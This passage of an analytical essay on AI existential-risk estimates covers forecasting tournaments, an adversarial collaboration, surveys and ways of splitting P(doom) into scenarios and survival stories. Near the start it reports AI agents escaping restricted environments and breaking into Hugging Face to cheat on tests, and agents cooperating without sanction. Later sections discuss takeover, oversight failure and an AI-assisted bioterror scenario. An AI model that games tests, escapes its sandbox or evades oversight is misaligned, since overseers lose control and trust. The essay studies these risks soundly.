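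Other incidents suggest that the problem affects more than one model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described similar cases of agents escaping restricted environments to cheat.

All this should raise estimates for takeover by many systems, since it makes unsanctioned cooperation much less hypothetical. It is weaker evidence that AI systems would try to keep power over people, because these agents were trying to get a passing score. It also matters for misuse, because agents that can break into a well-known technology company to cheat on a test could probably break into one for a criminal who asked.

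### Noah Smith's change of threat model

The economist and blogger Noah Smith raised his P(doom) in early 2026, some months before the attack on Hugging Face, though he had not become more worried about superintelligence. *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025) had treated the subject as a question of what a godlike AI might do to us. Smith thought then, and still thinks, that such an AI would have little reason to kill people.

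In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, the economist told podcast host Liron Shapira that he had been concentrating on Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios and neglecting more realistic ones. After seeing what AI agents could do, he came to expect AI to become highly intelligent and autonomous before it had a will of its own or stable goals. He compares AI at that stage to a genie, which is dangerous because of what people might wish for.

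Smith's main worry is now a biological attack. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he imagines a terrorist who removes the safeguards from a nearly state-of-the-art AI and has it design 100 viruses, break into automated laboratories around the world to make them, and release them all. Each virus is ten times as contagious as Covid, kills 90% of those infected, and spreads for a long time before causing symptoms.

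He ranks two other routes lower. He thinks an army of robots is not an immediate danger, because robots are still crude and for years AI will need people to act for it in the physical world. AI could also starve people by disabling the software in farm machinery once few humans could still repair it. But no company has a monopoly on AI, so people could probably ask another system to fix the damage. This would be less reassuring if the systems worked together, as OpenAI's agents later did.

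Smith does not know whether the virus attack is possible. He cites a test of practical laboratory problems on which virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. But answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. When Smith consulted GPT-5.2, its answer was that new viruses still needed testing in experiments.

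If all the viruses worked, everyone caught all of them, and surviving one did not help with the next, four viruses would leave about 800,000 people alive and six would leave about 8,000. Beyond six, adding viruses would matter much less than how many people avoided infection altogether, which is the same obstacle Vermeer's team found.

Smith had previously put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and that of civilisation collapsing at perhaps 1%. His new estimate of about 10% covers either outcome, so it is best compared with the earlier 1% rather than the 0.1%, which makes the increase roughly tenfold.

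Smith's 10% estimate has a weak basis. He says he asked several AI models, which began at about 1.5%, and "badgered" them with further considerations until they reached 10%. He also looked at a survey in which forecasters' answers clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that we had better act as if the higher group was right. That may be a sensible precaution, but it is not much evidence about the probability.

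His reason for moving in that direction is better. An estimate that considers only a hostile superintelligence omits every catastrophe that people might cause with an obedient AI, so adding a plausible one should raise the total. Adding it also changes which precautions would lower the total. Tighter control of virology laboratories could lower Smith's estimate a good deal but would barely change Yudkowsky's.

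## What surveys and structured debates show about the disagreement

Some researchers have studied the disagreement by asking people on both sides for forecasts, having them argue with each other for weeks, and searching their public statements for where their arguments diverge. The most thorough work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022 and in 2023 brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI.

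### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks from AI and other threats, and the organisers gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments. Ezra Karger, who helped to run it, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they held the tournament because people who debate policy on these risks assume the risks are big enough to matter, but seldom state their starting beliefs.

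In this tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates were 0.38% for AI-caused extinction, which is the Irish Times's figure, and 2.1% for a wider AI catastrophe. The AI experts' medians were 3% and 12%, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). Neither group persuaded the other much.

According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who estimated a high risk from AI also tended to estimate high risks from biological and nuclear disasters. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile civilisation is in general.

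We can already check some of the tournament's forecasts. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that later occurred. That figure is second-hand, but the olympiad forecasts also underestimated progress.

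These errors are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for AI, but less reason to distrust their extinction estimates, since someone can be wrong about the pace of progress and still be right that killing everyone is hard. The experts also erred in the same direction. The two groups often agreed about short-range developments while disagreeing about extinction, so we can't learn much about who is right on extinction by checking the short-range forecasts.

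Scott Alexander suggested that the groups had not converged because many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. They also had a dozen other questions to answer, so a couple of months of discussion might not have been enough to absorb the arguments.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested this idea in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

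The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

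At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the two groups still did not overlap.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. Another had shifted some probability towards AI takeovers that the study would not count as existential catastrophes.

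Ignorance of the other side's case does not seem to explain the result. In a survey afterwards, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents wrote. However, some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and it is easier to repeat an argument than to see why somebody finds it convincing.

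Participants in studies of this kind often fail to change an opponent's mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. These are participants' own accounts of whether anyone changed their mind, so the actual change might be smaller or larger. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed account of the AI study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

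### Agreement about AGI and disagreement about what follows

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, although people often suppose that they disagree about this.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
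| Economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Suppose that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only after it reaches the level in the first row. Dividing each group's final estimate by the probability it assigns to AI reaching that level gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. This gap is as wide as the one between their final estimates, so disagreement about whether we will reach AGI, at least on this definition, explains almost none of their disagreement about risk.

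Expectations about what happens afterwards explain far more of the disagreement. The concerned group expects that by 2045 AI will have displaced humans as the main force in the world, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The sceptics expect this by 2450. A typical sceptic thus expects AI to do most cognitive work better than people within this century, but people to remain in charge for centuries more. Some sceptics expected this because they thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

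The two dates are hard to interpret, though. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced us if people followed AI advisers that truly served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into AIs. Participants who expected equally powerful AI could have given very different dates if they answered these questions differently. The institute says it needs more research to explain why sceptics expect such a long delay, and in particular when they expect superintelligence.

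The groups' estimates are much closer in the last row of the table. The outcomes in that row include intentional or unintentional extinction, a 50% fall in the human population because of misaligned AI, and average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The concerned group put most of its 40% before 2100, while the sceptics spread their 30% more evenly over the thousand years.

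This question changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so the answers cannot show exactly how much each change mattered. The third row suggests that the longer period had a large effect. That row covers an outcome less extreme than extinction but keeps the 2100 deadline, and the groups' estimates are still 1% and 32%. Many sceptics, then, think that AI could go very badly wrong but that it will take much longer than the concerned group expects.

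### What the definition leaves out

In this study, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years starting before 2100.

This leaves out permanent disempowerment in a world that stays populous and productive. The 0.12% and 20% estimates therefore exclude most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, as well as any takeover that ends in such a world. The reader who questioned the dates put extinction at perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and thought the focus on extinction might be misleading.

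A wider definition would probably raise both figures, but we can't tell whether it would bring them closer. Sceptics who mainly doubt that AI could kill everyone might raise their estimates a good deal, while those who expect people to stay in charge until 2450 presumably wouldn't.

The wording of a question and the choice of respondents can greatly change an estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median estimate of 70% among 89 people who had just attended an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The question included severe disempowerment and assumed that nobody would impede AI development, and the attendees were hardly typical.

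### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

Resolving a good crux can in principle remove nearly all of a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so they would agree about the risk once they knew whether the growth had happened.

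The real participants disagreed sharply about explosive growth, as the table shows, but unlike Alice and Bob, they also disagreed about what it would mean for the risk. If growth did exceed 15% in some year before 2070, the median sceptic would still put the risk at only 0.5%, and if it did not, the median concerned participant would still put it at about 20%.

The best crux for 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. One pair of participants, called Blake and Yael in the study, gave the following forecasts.

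| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a no would narrow it. The study combines their probabilities into a 22% chance of a yes, using the geometric mean of their odds. At that chance, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement and report a slightly larger reduction of 1.22 points, or 5.35%. Blake and Yael are the middle pair when all 121 possible pairs are ranked by this measure.

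Most of the expected convergence on this question comes from the concerned group lowering its risk estimate slightly if the evidence fails to appear, rather than from both groups moving toward the middle. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes, but gave that answer only a 1% chance.

A very low estimate also limits how much a person can expect to change her mind. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later be above 1%, because a 10% chance of ending at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. 2030 is also early in the forecast period, with seventy years left in which the catastrophe might happen.

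Other news would probably widen the gap between the groups. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own risk estimates had halved. Riley, who put the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, who put it at 0.0000001%, thought such statements very unlikely and would keep the same estimate either way. Since the researchers probably won't say this, the gap between Riley and Claire should grow from 30 to about 34 percentage points.

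That question was the most informative for the concerned group. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. Each side would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though it might also be tribal loyalty.

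Several popular topics mattered very little. The median participant in each group would not change her estimate if she learned that US economic growth had averaged 4% from 2023 to 2030, that AI had written successful apps and academic reviews by itself, or that the US government required tests before deployment.

The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is such a demonstration, but it does not settle the METR question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the rest and would take a team of human engineers. If that is right, the answer in 2030 could be no even if AI had become alarming in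 other ways, and that answer should reassure the concerned group less than it expected.

### How much weight the collaboration can bear

The institute chose only twenty-two people, and it chose them because they disagreed. We can't infer from their medians how opinion divides among AI researchers or superforecasters in general. Open Philanthropy's recommendations also influenced who was in the concerned group, so the group may represent one school of thought better than others.

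Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. The METR question appeared in both sets with nearly the same wording. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic would raise her estimate to 0.25% in the quick version and to 1% in the longer one. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one. When answers shift this much with an hour's thought, a figure such as 5.35% shows only that the estimate is small.

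The study also asked about each event separately, not about several happening together. The sceptics might change their minds far more than their separate answers imply if METR found dangerous abilities, AI improved its own efficiency a hundredfold in a month, and an AI secretly swung an election. All the forecasts date from the spring of 2023, before AI agents could do much.

Despite those limits, the study is the best evidence against two common explanations for the disagreement: that one side has not heard the arguments, and that the two sides expect different things in the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the fate of other species, such as the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents after arriving there, and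 expected humans to fare badly once AI was much more capable than we are.

### Tools or agents

A larger survey found a related division. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning how much they agreed with nine statements drawn from his interviews with AI researchers. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

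The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

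These are tendencies rather than separate camps. About 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Safety researchers and academics disagreed much more about whether people could keep control of AI than about whether it would develop self-preservation drives. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35 on whether these drives will emerge. On whether we can always turn off AI that behaves badly, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. This fits the collaboration, in which people who expected AI to have similar abilities disagreed about what would follow.

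Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think people overstate the risks, with a correlation of −0.23.

That correlation is weak. Its square implies that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and worry may lead to familiarity instead, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on opinions. A short reading is a poor test, but the sceptics in the collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the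 subject and barely changed their views. Teaching people the vocabulary of AI safety seems unlikely to end the disagreement.

About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, a response rate similar to that of the AI Impacts survey, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study, so their averages could easily be unrepresentative of safety researchers in general. Field measured agreement with statements rather than estimates of probability, so two people who both "agree" that catastrophic risks are overstated might put the risk at 0.01% and 5%.

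### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak and colleagues analyzed what people had already said in public, which avoided the problem of recruiting participants. They used language models to go through 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, and break the guests' arguments about AI into conclusions and premises. They sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

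They found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about existential risk. They compared each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, and judged that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. They then looked in the contradictory pairs for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

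| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers talked most about current facts but rarely disagreed about them. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over how AI would bring about its effects or what would happen in the future. Koçak and colleagues summarize the division as design versus emergence. Some optimists argued that AI has no drive to harm us because it is a product of human design rather than evolution. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. This division is close to Field's contrast between tools and agents, though the two studies used quite different methods.

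The percentages are less exact than they look. One host chose the guests, who are mostly well-known people with strong views. An argument counts once for every argument opposing it, so it can appear in dozens of pairs. Speakers also left many premises unstated, including 42.5% of those about values, and the models had to fill them in. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction, but deciding which of several disagreements is the root one is much harder.

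The finding that values matter little should also be treated with some caution. Koçak and colleagues say that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion, but its main question asked for the probability of a precisely defined disaster that nearly everyone would consider terrible, so differences in values were unlikely to affect the answers much. Two people could have given the same probability even if one thought a comfortable life under AI control would be a catastrophe and the other thought it would be a fine future.

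## Splitting a risk estimate by scenario

Two people with very different estimates can find where they disagree by splitting both estimates the same way. They agree on a list of scenarios, then each estimates the probability of every scenario and the probability of a catastrophe within it. The pairs in the adversarial collaboration did this for one event at a time. With a full set of scenarios, two people can also see how much of the gap comes from their forecasts of AI capability and how much from their views about what capable AI would do.

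### The formula

If the scenarios are S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ, the total risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(S₁) × P(catastrophe | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(catastrophe | S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(catastrophe | Sₙ).

P(S₁) is the weight a person puts on the first scenario. The vertical bar means "given", so P(catastrophe | S₁) is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if that scenario occurs. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so optimists and pessimists can both use it.

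Levels of peak capability meet the condition that exactly one scenario comes true, because AI will have only one highest level within any given period. Threat models can overlap, since the same world could contain both a misaligned superintelligence and a terrorist with a designer virus. An estimator can avoid this overlap by dividing the risk according to which threat would cause the catastrophe first, or by dividing it by peak capability and considering all the threats together at each level.

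### A worked example

Suppose that two invented analysts, A and B, estimate the risk by 2100 using three levels of peak capability.

| Peak capability | A's weight | A's conditional risk | A's weight × risk | B's weight | B's conditional risk | B's weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below AGI | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.30 | 0.0005 | 0.015% |
| AGI | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.0% | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.3% |
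| Superintelligence | 0.70 | 0.40 | 28.0% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 29.0% | 1.00 | | 0.8% |

A's total is about 36 times B's. Nearly all of A's risk comes from superintelligence, while more than a third of B's comes from AGI.

Combining B's weights with A's conditional risks gives 7.0%, and combining A's weights with B's conditional risks gives 3.6%. Each result is far from both original totals, so the analysts disagree substantially about both capability and danger.

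The number of percentage points each disagreement accounts for depends on the order in which A adopts B's assumptions. If A adopts B's weights first, her estimate falls by 22.0 points, and adopting B's conditional risks then lowers it by another 6.2. If she adopts the conditional risks first, her estimate falls by 25.4 points, and adopting the weights then lowers it by only 2.8. Whichever change comes first accounts for more of the gap, because A's high weight on superintelligence matters much more when the risk from superintelligence is 40% than when it is 5%. Averaging the two orders assigns about 12.4 points of the gap to the weights and 15.8 to the conditional risks.

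The order matters much less if we compare ratios. Switching to B's weights divides the estimate by a little over four in either order, and switching to B's conditional risks divides it by a little over eight.

### What each kind of gap calls for

If A and B disagreed only about the weights, they would need better evidence about AI progress to resolve it. They could agree in advance on what would count as evidence, such as whether AI research keeps speeding up when the supply of chips stops growing. By 2100, they would also know how capable AI had become.

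If A and B both thought superintelligence would bring a 40% risk of catastrophe, they should both want strong precautions ready in case anyone came close to building it, even though B would expect never to use them. They might still argue about how much to spend on those precautions now.

Better forecasts of capability will not settle a disagreement about conditional risks. If superintelligence arrived tomorrow, A would put the risk at 40% and B at 5%. The gap would widen from 28 points to 35, though A's estimate would then be only eight times B's. To get closer, A and B would have to discuss whether training produces the goals developers want, and whether people could keep control of a system with the wrong ones. Tests of whether AI systems hide their aims would help, as would the record of how quickly people regain control after incidents. But A and B may not get decisive evidence about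 superintelligence until someone builds it, and by then it could be too late to use that evidence.

They could split the conditional risk further. A might reach 40% by assigning an 80% chance to a superintelligence having dangerous goals and a 50% chance to it then defeating us. If B accepted the 50% but put the chance of dangerous goals at only 10%, they would disagree only about the goals and could concentrate on how those would form.

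### Agreeing on the total for different reasons

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the risk into four steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have gone a certain way:

- *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- *p*₂ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer interfere.
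- *p*₃ is the chance that it is misaligned when it does.
- *p*₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at the start is not corrigible, meaning that it would not correct those goals if they later turned out to be harmful.

There are two ways for this to end in disaster, so the total is

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

The second term also covers an AI that could look after people well for a century and then destroy them. For example, its factories might release a pollutant that seems harmless at first, and the AI might refuse to change course when people discover the danger.

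Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of these four probabilities, so they made up sets of values that roughly reproduce well-known estimates of the total risk. Someone who gives 50% to each step gets a total of 19%. Someone who is certain transformative AI will come, but gives 30% to takeover, 30% to misalignment and 50% to failure of corrigibility, gets 20%. If transformative AI arrived, the first person's estimate would double to about 38%, while the second person's would not change.

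They would also have different priorities. Both would highly value preventing transformative AI, but the second person thinks it is coming anyway and would put her effort into keeping people in charge.

The tree leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge, and it assumes that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover. It would need another branch to cover the scenario Noah Smith fears, in which a terrorist uses an obedient AI.

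### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end by asking how humanity could escape destruction. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If we survive, one of the premises must be false, and there are two main ways for each of them to fail. The first two of these "survival stories" stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and the other two make it survivable:

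- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds AI that could destroy us.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to such AI.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

Cappelen and colleagues use "extremely powerful" to cover both superintelligent AI and millions of human-level systems that control much of the economy and many weapons. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. This definition excludes cases where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, so some forms of permanent disempowerment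 would count as survival.

They also consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes every story harder to believe. LeCun may be right that AI needs new ideas, but researchers would have thousands of years to find them. A ban would have to last just as long, even though every country would gain by breaking it. Alignment would have to survive competition for resources between people and AI, and any resentment, or something like it, caused by our attempts to control AI.

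Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because even a 0.1% chance of disastrous failure each year would mean a 63% chance of such a failure within a thousand years. AI could help to make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect the balance between danger and safety to fluctuate, and a single bad period could be enough for a disaster.

### From survival stories to P(doom)

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of no technical plateau, multiply it by the chance of no ban given no plateau, and continue in the same way through alignment and oversight. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where we survive as soon as one lands heads.

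The table shows estimates for their five imaginary people. The first four columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying the failure chances for the two plateaus gives the probability of extremely powerful AI. Multiplying those for alignment and oversight gives the risk if such AI exists.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Weight on extremely powerful AI | Conditional risk | P(doom) |
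|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan have most faith in different stories, but they assign almost the same probability to AI becoming extremely powerful. Nearly all of the gap between their risk estimates, 21.6% and 47.9%, comes from what they think would happen after that.

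Moderate differences on each story become enormous when multiplied. The pessimist gives each story a ninth of the chance that the strong optimist does, and her P(doom) is 6,561 times as high. (The paper wrongly applies this figure to the chance of survival. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.)

Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties with each story justify a P(doom) of at least 5%. Even someone who gave the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would need more than 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to get below 5%. Cappelen and colleagues regard this as a strong commitment, but many sceptics would readily accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think that keeping control of AI is not especially hard. The 5% figure depends on how convincing the difficulties are, which the multiplication does not measure.

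The stories also suggest different priorities for safety work. If a technical plateau will save us, safety researchers should concentrate on ordinary harms such as misinformation. If our survival depends on alignment, they should study AI goals, and perhaps we should treat AI systems well so that they have less reason to fight us. If it depends on oversight, researchers should develop better tools to detect and disable dangerous systems.

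Cappelen and colleagues want people to be ready to use an AI accident to argue for a ban, though they do not conclude that we should allow accidents. They imagine a safety tool that stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city is unharmed, nobody restricts AI, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. Someone who puts most of her hope in oversight would probably see the saved city as evidence that oversight works.

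### What the survival stories leave out

The philosopher Dung objects that the list may leave out some ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AIs might hold each other back, even if most of them were misaligned and people controlled none of them. The original paper treats this as an unusual case of oversight, but people would not be detecting or disabling anything. If an analyst forgets such a possibility when she estimates the chance that oversight works, her P(doom) will be too high.

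Lists of ways humanity could be destroyed have the opposite weakness, because omitting a route makes the estimate too low. Dung therefore suggests using both methods, with survival stories giving an upper bound on the risk and destruction stories a lower bound. If someone's lower bound were higher than her upper bound, she would know she had made a mistake.

Carlsmith's 5.1% could be a lower bound in this sense, since it covers only one kind of catastrophe. It is just below the moderate optimist's 6.25%, but the two are hard to compare because Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and the other covers thousands of years. The bounds also depend on the accuracy of the probabilities used to calculate them. Someone who is far too pessimistic about alignment will get too high a figure even from an incomplete list of disasters.

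In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound and agree to add rival AIs as a fifth survival story. They doubt that the bound is much too high, and compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You might list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if he stayed away for some other reason. But we know a lot about why people miss parties, and we have no past cases of superintelligence to show how people might survive it.

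Adding a story called "anything else" does not help much. Grossi (2025) points out in *What are the odds?* that a person with no idea how likely this story is might give it 50%, which would cut the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 3.1%. If she then learned that "anything else" consisted of four separate stories and gave each of them 50%, the total would fall to 0.4%, a sixteenth of the moderate optimist's estimate, even though she had learned nothing about AI.

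Grossi also thinks the 6.25% estimate is too low for someone who starts out undecided about every story. Some oversight relies on aligned AI to watch other AI, so it is useless once alignment has failed. If half of all possible oversight is of this kind, the chance that oversight works after alignment fails drops from 50% to 25%, and P(doom) rises to 9.4%. Counting a successful ban as another kind of oversight raises it to 10.4%.

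This is a good warning against choosing 50% for each story without thinking about how the stories are connected. It is less of an objection to the formula, which already uses the probability that oversight works if alignment has failed. Someone who chose 50% with that condition in mind would have allowed for the problem.

Grossi's other example is harder to fit into a sequence of separate steps. A serious accident might lead governments to cut funding for AI research, and a powerful AI might emerge anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then know less about how to control it than if they had continued the research. A failed ban can therefore make oversight less likely to work, and an analyst has to account for this when estimating the later steps.

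### Conditional trees

A forecaster can also split an estimate using a tree of future events. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to a serious AI incident by 2030. If it happens, she gives a 50% chance that governments will restrict AI, and she puts the risk of extinction at 4% if they do and 10% if they don't. Without an incident, she puts the risk at 5%. Multiplying the probability of each of the three branches by its risk and adding the results gives a total risk of 5.4%.

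Such a tree is useful because we may learn something soon from its early branches, but it is hard to choose events that matter. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to choose them at the Forecasting Research Institute.

They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the study defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The interviewers then asked for events that would change that estimate a lot and that the person considered at least 10% likely, either outright or given an earlier event in the tree.

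McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions that would each resolve to a clear yes or no. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely a yes was for each question, and how likely they would consider extinction after a yes and after a no.

From these answers they calculated each question's value of information, which depends on how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her estimate. Say that she puts the risk of extinction at 1%. One event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 5.5%, while its absence would lower it to 0.5%. On average the answer would move her by 0.9 points. Another event would raise her estimate all the way to 50%, but she thinks it has only a 0.1% chance of happening. That answer would move her by only about 0.1 points on average, because she almost certainly won't see the event. (The study's own measure is more technical,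 but it also combines the size of the change with its likelihood.)

The final scores are percentages of the maximum possible value. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public forecasting sites. The table shows the five best from each set.

| Questions from the interviews | Score | Questions from forecasting sites | Score |
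|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Researchers succeed in aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |
| AI systems take away many people's rights or access to basic services | 3.55% | A machine passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
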